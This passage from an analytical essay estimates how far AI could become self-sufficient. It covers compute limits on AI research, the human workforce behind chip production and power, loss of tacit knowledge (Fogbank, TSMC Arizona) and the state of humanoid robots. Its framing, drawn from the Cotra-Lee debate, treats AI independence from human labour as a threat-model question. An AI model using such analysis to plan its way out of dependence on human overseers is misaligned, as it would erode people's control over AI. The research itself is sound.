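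About 43,000 H100s running at 30% of top speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, so such a run would use 2.5% of that. Kaplan thought that a developer that didn't limit the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train its models. If the world stopped making chips, the existing ones could train many more generations of models, but a laboratory could no longer speed up its search for better algorithms by buying more hardware.

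Kaplan's figures do not show how much of the algorithmic progress came from people and how much from AI. Both contribute, and only the companies have detailed records of the split.

### From AI research to other work

An AI that is excellent at AI research might still be poor at making chips. Davidson and colleagues expect AI laboratories to automate software research before chip research, because the laboratories have detailed records of their own work and can test new algorithms entirely on computers. Chip researchers work at other companies, often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas on physical equipment.

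*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

General ability carries over between fields to some extent. The Absolute Zero models improved at mathematics although they had practised only on code. AI research can also produce learning algorithms that need less experience of a new field. An AI that could learn how pumps fail from ten broken pumps would be far more useful than one that needed a thousand, but it would still need data from those ten pumps.

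AI could therefore become superhuman at designing AI while remaining mediocre at much other work. To become cognitive AGI, it would need enough experience of other computer-based jobs, through records, software or contact with the people who do them. Physical work would require still more experience from outside the data centre.

### How far existing chips could take AI

If people kept the power on and repaired the computers but did no more AI research, today's models would probably make some progress, since they can already write code, run experiments and improve whatever a program can measure. Nobody has shown that they could choose a productive line of research and keep it going for years. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it is plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone (*Analysis of limiting pre-training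 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). If they are right, AI might take over the remaining steps of AI research without a larger pretraining run or any new chips.

What would happen next depends mainly on the elasticity. In the pessimistic case, a fixed supply of compute holds research output to twice today's level. If output had previously doubled every year, all past research would equal about 1.4 years of work at today's pace, and five years at twice today's pace would make cumulative research 7.9 times as large. If r is 1.2, algorithms would become 12 times as efficient, compared with 64 times if output had kept doubling. The gains would get steadily smaller after that.

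In the optimistic case, better algorithms also make experiments more informative, and r stays above 1. Progress would then accelerate until software approached its limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could eventually have the same effect as about 13 orders of magnitude more compute, or roughly four improvements as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That limit is very uncertain because no one knows how efficient the best possible algorithms are. The evidence on r and on the elasticity is too weak to show which case is closer to the truth.

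Even the optimistic case needs people to keep the data centre running. If repairs stopped too, better software could make up for the lost chips for a time by getting more out of the working machines, but it could not replace the broken ones.

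## How many people does it take to make and power AI chips?

Replacing a broken AI chip takes mines, chemical works and factories on three continents, along with the people who run them. Nobody has counted these people, but tracing the path of a single AI accelerator, a processor for training and running AI models, gives a rough idea of who they are.

### From quartz to a working data centre

Chip makers get their silicon from quartz. A furnace removes the oxygen, and companies such as Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States purify the remaining silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is foreign. Wafer makers melt the silicon, pull a single large crystal from it and saw the crystal into discs 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of these wafers. Wafer makers also need a rarer, high-purity quartz, mainly for the crucibles that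 hold the molten silicon. Most of it comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Cotra lists mining this quartz among the jobs AI would have to take over.

The Taiwanese company TSMC turns the wafers into processors for Nvidia and most other designers. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) report in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that the company has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan, and that the island has over 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips.

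To make one layer of a chip, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material beneath, add metal or insulation, and polish the surface flat. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips would survive a thousand steps. For 90% to survive, each step can ruin only about one in ten thousand.

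Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce extreme ultraviolet light. ASML buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the other chipmaking equipment.

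An accelerator also needs fast memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory chips. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side in one package, and companies such as ASE and Amkor do some of the packaging and testing. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble the servers. Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet of 72 processors introduced in 2024, has over a million parts and draws about 120 kilowatts.

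The servers go into a building that needs its own connection to the grid. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, and AI accounted for only part of it. Delivering the power can be harder than generating it, because high-voltage lines sometimes take longer to plan and build than power stations. Some housing developers in west London learned in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection, partly because data centres had taken so much of the local grid's capacity.

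### What the staff of a chip factory do

A leading chip factory is already highly automated. Carriers on ceiling rails move wafers between machines in sealed boxes, software decides which machine comes next, and people rarely touch a wafer. The staff clean and repair the machines, replace worn parts, watch the measurements for signs of drift and adjust the settings. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee supposed that machines already did most of the routine work and that people were there mainly to fix them, including at night.

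The first three factories at TSMC's new site in Arizona will employ about 6,000 people directly, or about 2,000 each, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026). If each factory is as large as the one in Krishnan's estimate, it could make about 21 million H100-sized processors a year, more than 10,000 per employee.

Wages are a small part of the cost. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion at its Arizona site and expects to employ more than 18,000 people there, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). That is almost $15 million for each permanent job, while ten years' pay at $200,000 a year would be $2 million. Lee asked why replacing the staff would be hugely profitable if the factory ran no faster without them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that a shortage of trained people holds back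 new factories. Cotra added that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected.

Building a factory takes more people than running it. Evertiq reports a projection of more than 40,000 construction jobs during the years of building in Arizona, over twice the permanent staff. An AI population that only maintained itself could do without most of the builders for some time. A growing population, which Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires, would need them or their replacements.

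### A rough headcount

The table gives the approximate workforce at each stage. Most of the company figures come from recent annual reports, with some rounding. The figures for silicon and server assembly are guesses, because those companies also make many other things. The data-centre figure is the Uptime Institute's 2021 forecast for 2025. The power figure is 1.5% of the roughly 20 million people who generate and deliver electricity worldwide.

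| Stage | Main companies | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and wafers | Wacker, Hemlock, Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | 40,000 |
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, Synopsys, Cadence | 80,000 |
| Factory equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron | 130,000 |
| Processors | TSMC | 83,000 |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 170,000 |
| Packaging and testing | ASE, Amkor | 120,000 |
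| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | 200,000 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | 2,300,000 |
| Power for data centres | Utilities and grid operators | 300,000 |

The total is about 3.4 million direct workers. Much of their work is not for AI, since the same companies also make phone chips and the same data centres also store people's photos. If a quarter of the work is for AI, the figure falls to about 860,000. But a company that cut its output by three-quarters could not lay off three-quarters of its experts, because it would still need someone who understood each kind of machine.

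The direct workers depend on workers at suppliers, including copper miners, chemical workers, lorry drivers and the makers of pumps and valves. Evertiq's figures for Arizona imply about 1.1 indirect jobs for each job on the site. In 2021 the US Semiconductor Industry Association put the number at 5.7, but it included jobs in the shops and services where employees spend their wages. For the upper estimate, three supplier workers for each direct worker is a reasonable guess.

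The last group feeds, houses, treats and trains everybody else, including its own members. Let N be the number of direct workers and suppliers, and let s be the share of all work that goes into supporting workers and their families. The total workforce T then has to satisfy T = N + sT, so

T = N / (1 − s).

Households and governments consume about three-quarters of world output, which suggests that s is about 0.75 and T is four times N.

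| Group | Lower estimate (millions) | Upper estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct workers | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Suppliers' workers | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| Those who feed, house and train them | 5.4 | 41 |
| Total | 7 | 55 |

Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Their figure is plausible on this count only if it includes the last group or if there are many suppliers. Training the workers is itself a large undertaking. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC has set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities, and *Education partnerships at the core of TSMC Arizona's talent strategy* (Choong, 2026) describes the company's efforts to do something similar in the United States.

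Nobody collects the data needed for a firm number. Official statistics classify workers by industry, and copper miners don't know how much of their copper will end up in data centres. The answer also depends on which workers count as needed. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but no grid could run with only 1.5% of its staff. If AI needs the full staff of every grid it draws on, power alone could add millions of workers to the lower estimate.

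The number of people needed also depends on the period considered. Losing the grid operators would affect AI within a day or so, but losing the lecturers who train chip engineers might not affect it for a decade. Cotra has called for a detailed map of the whole chain to answer the question "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?"

### The smallest population for modern technology

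The science fiction writer Charles Stross asked the broader question of how many people it would take to maintain the present level of technology in his 2010 essay "Insufficient Data". His answer, which Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes, was between 100 million and one billion. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union and the industrial parts of East Asia.

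Stross argued that small specialities need so many people because they have to train replacements. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces, he imagined a niche with only 500 workers. It would have to train about 20 new ones a year, which implies 25-year careers, and it would also need teachers. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists.

Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* estimates that about 600 million people could support modern technology. The estimate includes 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who produce America's imports, and another 100 million who supply those producers. A much smaller population might also be enough.

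The world has about 2.3 people for every worker, so including families raises the headcount's totals to roughly 17 million and 126 million people. The higher total is close to Stross's lower bound. His civilisation also has airlines and hospitals, which machines would not need for themselves. A program doesn't retire after 25 years, so a niche that AI had taken over would not need 20 trainees a year.

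### More research for each new chip

All these estimates are for keeping present technology going, but improving chips also takes research. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that sustaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

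In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of more than thirty chip and equipment companies and dividing it by the wage of a highly educated worker. Because they did not count actual people, a laboratory that bought an expensive machine would appear to have hired more researchers. On their most conservative measure, the estimated number of researchers increased eightfold between 1971 and 2014.

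Research effort rose 18-fold over those 43 years, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as annual effort, the number r from the software feedback loop was about 5 for chips, compared with estimates of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software. AI researchers might therefore speed up chip development considerably, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

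But they would need more than time to think, because part of the 18-fold increase was spending on equipment and materials. A better chip design also adds no computing power until somebody has equipped a factory to make the chip.

### When the experts disappear

People can lose a technology even when they still have the documents. In Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), the political scientist Henry Farrell responded to Stross by warning that small populations can lose skills. The title refers to a disputed theory that the people of Tasmania lost some technology after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. One commenter argued that a group with a good enough archive could recover any skill it needed. Another noted that most people discussing Stross's essay thought documents would not be enough without living experts to explain the subtleties.

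Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers is an extreme case of this. He guessed that recovery might take decades. Patel and colleagues say much the same about restoring advanced chip production from zero, but they give no calculation.

Everyone else would lack tacit knowledge. For example, two etching machines of the same model can give slightly different results, and an engineer who has looked after both knows how to correct for this. Even these engineers don't always know which details matter. Intel long dealt with this through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory copied even the details of the old one that had no known effect.

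The United States once lost this kind of knowledge about Fogbank, a secret material in its W76 nuclear warheads. Production stopped after the last of these warheads left the factory in 1989. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the warheads. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

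The agency built a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 it discovered that the final batches had problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for a substitute material and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready.

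The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article that traced the problem to the new Fogbank being too pure. The old process had left in an essential impurity, and the agency had to change the new process to put it back. The original staff may not have known that the impurity mattered, in which case even a complete record of what they knew would have omitted that fact.

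Fogbank is weaker evidence for Lee than it first appears, because poor management caused some of the delay. GAO found that the agency had stopped funding work at the pilot plant in 2003 and had dropped its search for a substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputed that the affair showed a loss of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give the work some priority. In a statement that the Center published, the agency said that retirements had made the task harder but that the new material was at least as good as the old.

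Recovery was therefore possible without most of the original staff, but it took eight years from the decision to restart, for one material and with help from national laboratories. A restarted chip industry would have to recover thousands of processes. Teams could work on many of them at once, but not all independently, because a fault in the silicon or the gases can spoil every later step.

### Moving a factory's know-how to Arizona

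TSMC's expansion to Arizona tested whether a company can transfer its know-how to another country while its experts are still alive. TSMC had tried this before in Washington State, where it set up a factory called WaferTech in 1996. Patel and colleagues report that operations there took four years to stabilize. Profit margins on identical products remained 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan.

Starting in April 2021, TSMC brought hundreds of young American engineers to Tainan for 12 to 18 months of training to staff its Arizona fab, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported that the company still could not find enough skilled workers and postponed production to 2025. In April 2024, Gruber (2024), quoting the news site Rest of World, put the Arizona staff at about 2,200, about half of whom had come from Taiwan. TSMC also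 brought over construction companies it had worked with for years.

Working habits had to move along with technical knowledge. Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and described a company struggling to combine Taiwanese and American ways of working. SemiVision's *Taiwan vs. U.S. Workplace Culture* argues from engineers' accounts that habits of communicating and making decisions are much harder to transfer than equipment. These habits are also tacit knowledge, although they belong to a team more than to any one engineer. Copies of one AI would have fewer of these problems because they would start with the same habits.

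The transfer eventually worked. By October 2024 the share of usable chips, called the yield, was about 4 percentage points higher in Arizona than at comparable factories in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2024). Patel and colleagues point out that engineers in Taiwan had already spent more than two years perfecting the process, and that Arizona began with small chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer with an average of D per square centimetre, the yield of chips with area A is approximately

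Y = e^(−DA).

With one defect per ten square centimetres, the yield is 90% for a chip of 1 square centimetre, about the size of those first products. The yield falls to 45% for a chip of 8 square centimetres, like Nvidia's largest processors. However, designers can save some of the damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts.

TSMC's first Arizona factory was increasing production and contributing to profits by July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The figure in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) covers only chips for Apple. But the factory still depends on engineers and materials from Asia, and sometimes on suppliers TSMC knows less well. TSMC makes its own arrangements for gases in Taiwan but uses an outside company, Linde, in Arizona. When Linde's plant had an outage, impure gas ruined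 millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The factory's profit fell from $140 million in one quarter to $1.4 million in the next.

The Arizona case therefore shows that chip makers can pass on tacit knowledge, though it took several years and hundreds of relocated experts. Because the newcomers could ask these experts, the case is not evidence that they could have recovered the knowledge from manuals.

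### Could AI learn what the engineers know?

Cotra's first answer to Lee was that companies would already have trained AI on this work because automating it would be profitable. The Arizona delay supports her argument, since TSMC would have gained a great deal from an AI that could do a missing engineer's job. Cotra thinks neither regulation nor habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were good enough. If chip companies were slow to adopt them, AI companies could buy or build their own factories.

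Collier objected that although chip factories may be worth automating, they rely on thousands of components from further up the supply chain, and there is less incentive to train an AI for each of those jobs. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would learn many of these jobs at around the same time, much as language models did with coding and essay writing. Fogbank suggests another difficulty. An AI trained on a factory's records learns only from what people chose to measure, and they may not have measured the impurity.

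Her second answer, that AI could read the textbooks and learn the rest by trial and error, fits Fogbank better, since that is roughly how the agency recovered the process. How fast AI learned would depend on how long each trial took. If every trial meant sending a wafer through the whole factory for three months, even a brilliant engineer could learn from only four successive trials a year. Engineers avoid much of this delay by testing a few steps at a time and trying many settings in parallel, and AI could do the same.

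AI already does some chip design work. Google's AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2021, decides where to place the blocks of a circuit. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego could not reproduce its advantage over older methods, and Google replied that the group had not trained the system properly before testing it. The design-software company Synopsys sells a program that searches for better layouts, and by early 2023 its customers had used it on 100 commercial chips. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve code, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and engineers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip.

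In the factories, machine-learning programs sort images of defects, predict which machines are about to fail and help schedule the wafers. TSMC also uses Nvidia's software to calculate the patterns on its lithography masks. Nvidia said in 2024 that 350 of its systems could do calculations that had taken 40,000 ordinary ones, though most of this gain came from faster hardware rather than AI. These programs make engineers more productive, but people still decide what to do about unfamiliar faults and carry out most repairs.

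In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research compared engineers with algorithms. They simulated an etching process and had both look for settings that would meet a target while spending as little as possible on experiments. The engineers did better at the start, when they could use their experience to get roughly the right result, while the algorithms did better at the final fine-tuning. The cheapest method was to have an expert start and an algorithm finish, which cost half as much as the best engineer working alone.

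This experiment is a small-scale version of the dispute between Lee and Cotra, and it partly supports both. Experience was valuable, but trial and error could replace some of it. The algorithms began with no knowledge of etching, whereas a language model would have been trained on textbooks and might need less help at the start. But the experiment was a simulation, so it didn't test physical work such as opening and cleaning a machine.

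## Can robots do the physical work?

An AI would need a body as well as knowledge to open and clean a chip-making machine. Factories already use about five million robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). But most of these are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement, and people still load, adjust and repair them. A self-sufficient AI would need machines to do those jobs too. Several companies are trying to build a humanoid robot that can do all of them and work wherever a person can.

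### What humanoid robots do now

The market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the total in its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The forecast looks likely to hold, because Counterpoint had counted over 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

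Other counts differ by a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry group's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The two counts may define humanoids differently. Both sources report that Chinese companies make about 97% of humanoid robots. Figure and Agility, two of the best-funded American makers, shipped only about 150 robots each in 2025, according to a rival's prospectus cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

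Few of these robots do work that an AI economy would need. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and another 19% went to jobs such as greeting and guiding customers. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places.

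The cheapest humanoid costs less than $1,600, but Daily Maverick quotes Counterpoint as saying that such robots are for interacting with people rather than for industrial work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) lists the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 as about $13,500. Industrial models cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, according to *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026).

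Blake also says that a humanoid runs for only two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last eight to twelve. Live in the Future describes robots at Amazon that work for 30 minutes and then recharge for nine. On that schedule, it takes 13 robots to do the continuous work of ten. The extra robots add to the cost, but that would not stop an AI from using them. A machine that stays in one place can plug into the mains.

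Breakdowns could be a bigger problem. No one seems to have published how many hours a humanoid works between failures. The best evidence comes from BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where earlier robots made by the company Figure helped build more than 30,000 cars. According to the investment-research site Sacra, the main reliability lessons concerned the electronics in the forearm and wrist, which Figure redesigned for its next model. Forty of the new robots now work at the plant, alongside roughly 11,000 people.

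BMW is expanding its humanoid robot trials there and in Leipzig, but eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) still describes them as tests. People are also still faster than humanoid robots in car factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

### Unfamiliar tasks

Robots do more in tests than in paid work. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, develops models that can control many kinds of robot. These models take camera images and an instruction in words and produce the robot's movements. The company's *π0.5* (2025) introduced a model that could do cleaning tasks in homes it had not seen in training.

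Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test of a later model on a pair of heavy industrial arms with simple two-fingered grippers. The company had never recorded these arms folding laundry, and they move quite differently from the small robot that supplied its laundry data. The model still folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, The Decoder reports. Human operators with an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience did no better on their first try at the task with the same arms.

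The model had more trouble with an air fryer. When the only instruction was to load a sweet potato, the robot made several false starts and finished part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several of these sessions, the researchers trained a second model to supply the steps, and the robot could then do the task without a person's help.

In the hardest published test of this kind, Figure's robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

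A robot can perform fairly well at each step and still have a low success rate for whole tasks. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a 56% success rate means that each step fails about 3% of the time. To finish 99.9% of tasks, the robot would have to cut its failure rate per step nearly 600-fold, to one in 20,000. It would need far less improvement if it could notice its mistakes and try again, provided that the mistakes did no lasting damage, as dropping a silicon wafer would.

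Commercial use is less advanced than these tests. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reports better results from each new version on Physical Intelligence's website, but it still employs people who step in remotely when a robot needs help. Physical Intelligence also offers the models to outside developers, who can upload their own data to adapt a model to each job (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence had no revenue as of October 2026, although it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion.

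### How robots learn

Much of the training data for skilled movements comes from people who operate robots by remote control. The robot records camera images and its joint movements. A model then learns from these recordings to predict the operator's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

Models can also learn from videos of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to collect huge amounts of first-person video with Brookfield, a company that owns more than 100,000 homes. This kind of data made a large difference in the test in 30 homes, where a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour finished only 9% of tasks. But although a video shows where a hand goes, it doesn't show how hard the hand presses.

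Simulators produce experience much faster than people can. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the part of the system that keeps the robot balanced learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. The environments differed in their physical properties so that the robot could cope with a real floor that matched none of them exactly. Simulation works well for walking because the physics is fairly simple. A crumpled shirt or a rusty bolt is much harder to simulate, and two researchers from Physical Intelligence say in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data is not enough by itself.

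A robot can also improve by trial and error on real objects. Physical Intelligence introduced a model in November 2025 that became faster and more reliable through practice, and π0.7 learned from records of that practice. The records included clumsy attempts, which the researchers labelled as slow or poor so that π0.7 could learn from them without imitating them. However, practice on real objects takes time, and someone has to reset the objects between attempts, for example by putting shirts back in the basket.

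All this data is scarce because nobody had a reason to collect it before. People wrote trillions of words for one another long before language models existed, but they did not record the forces and joint angles involved in doing laundry. Read aloud at about three tokens a second, the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text would last 28 billion hours. Ten thousand full-time robot operators would need about 1,400 years to record that many hours. This is only a rough measure of the gap, since an hour of video and movement contains more information than an hour of speech.

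The shortage might not last if robots became useful enough to sell in large numbers. Ten million robots working around the clock would record three times that many hours in a year, though much of the recording would be repetitive. The difficult part is making the first few million good enough for people to buy.

### Is the problem the hands or the control?

Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough and lack only the control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and machines can do skilled work when people control them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no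 sense of touch. He concludes that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot. In her debate with Lee, Cotra also thought that "brains" were more likely than bodies to be holding robots back.

Surgery is Binder's best example. For years, most surgical robots gave the surgeon no sense of touch, and surgeons learned to judge force by watching the tissue move. The split hook is a less convincing example because its user usually has a healthy hand on the other side and can feel the pull of the cable through the shoulder harness. All these machines also rely on people nearby to set them up and repair them.

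Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, takes nearly the opposite view. In his 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he argues that human skill depends on touch. The palm and fingers have about 17,000 touch receptors, and robots have nothing comparable. If he is right, recording more video will not help much, because video doesn't capture touch. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Collier mentioned the common reply that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as some driverless cars use lidar because cameras are worse than human eyes.

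Lee agrees with Brooks about hands and is at least as worried about wear. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days.

Having a skilled person operate the robot helps separate these explanations. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the robot's body is good enough for that job and the software needs to improve. In the laundry test, the software did as well as skilled operators did on their first attempt. The remaining failures could be due to the crude grippers or to the operators' lack of practice with those arms. Retesting the operators after a month of practice would help show which. Figure's result in the 30 homes is clearer because better data raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, so the robot's body cannot have been the main obstacle at 9%.

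Binder therefore seems to be right about housework and packing. The evidence is much weaker for jobs that people do by feel, such as starting a bolt inside a machine where no camera can see it. Blake says that robot hands still regularly fail when they have to adjust to an object as they handle it, and that humanoids cannot reliably open different kinds of packaging. Figure's latest robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, so its designers evidently thought better sensing was worth paying for.

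Better control also requires better perception, which does not automatically come with better reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The test probably overstates how often models misread an ordinary scene, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. A robot can also move its camera and look again. But a model that reasons well may still misjudge physical details, such as which of two cables lies on top.

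Lee's point about wear is harder to test because companies publish so little about it, but wear matters because the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts as well as how many factories make each year. At 50,000 a year, the fleet would level off at 500,000 if robots lasted ten years, but at only about 1,000 if they lasted a week.

Frequent breakdowns would matter far less if repairs were quick. If each robot broke down every week but needed only two hours' work from another robot, repairs would take up about 1% of the fleet's time, as long as spare parts kept coming. Whether robots can repair one another may therefore matter more for self-sufficiency than how often they fail. They cannot yet do this reliably. The Chinese company AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, counts long-term maintenance among several "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype, according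 to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### From prototype to large numbers

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of how long a working robot takes to become common. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Uber still handles far more, with over 30 million trips and deliveries a day.

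Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reports. But they still make mistakes that few people would make. Several drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It said nobody had been hurt. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

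Lee recalled that Waymo's software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He expects the same with humanoid robots. Once a prototype has all the abilities of a human body, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to put at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots to work.

If production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2036. If it tripled every year, as it is on course to do in 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2033. The research firm Omdia's forecast of more than a million a year by the early 2030s, reported by Fortune (2026), is closer to doubling. Lee's lower figure of ten years is therefore about right for steady doubling, but his ten years start only when a good enough prototype exists.

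Waymo is an imperfect guide to robots in general. A car never has to pick anything up, so Waymo did not have to build robotic hands. But a mistake at 60 miles an hour can kill someone, while a robot in a factory without people could make far more mistakes before they mattered. Part of Waymo's delay came from meeting a safety standard that a machine economy would not need.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how quickly a much more capable AI could have done the same thing. Human engineers spent years on software that can only drive. A general-purpose AI might have worked out what the patrol cars were doing, and might learn a new job from a few examples. It would still have needed factories to build the robotaxis and depots to maintain them.

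Lee's other example is Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. He saw them at George Mason University six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee was not sure why, but he suspected that the robots needed too much engineering and maintenance for a business with thin profits.

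Starship's delivery robots show that a robot can work well and still spread slowly. Better AI could reduce the engineering and perhaps the maintenance they need, but it would not make people pay more for food delivery. An AI company short of chips would have a much stronger reason to buy robots for a chip factory.

### Why a robot need not look like a person

People designed factories around human hands, which is partly why factories need dexterous workers. Binder points out that a robot's makers can mount a drill on its arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip the drill and pull the trigger. Similarly, AI programs write code without typing on keyboards. Some machines sold as humanoids already depart from the human form. The Chinese company Galbot, for example, sells one with two arms and wheels for moving heavy loads.

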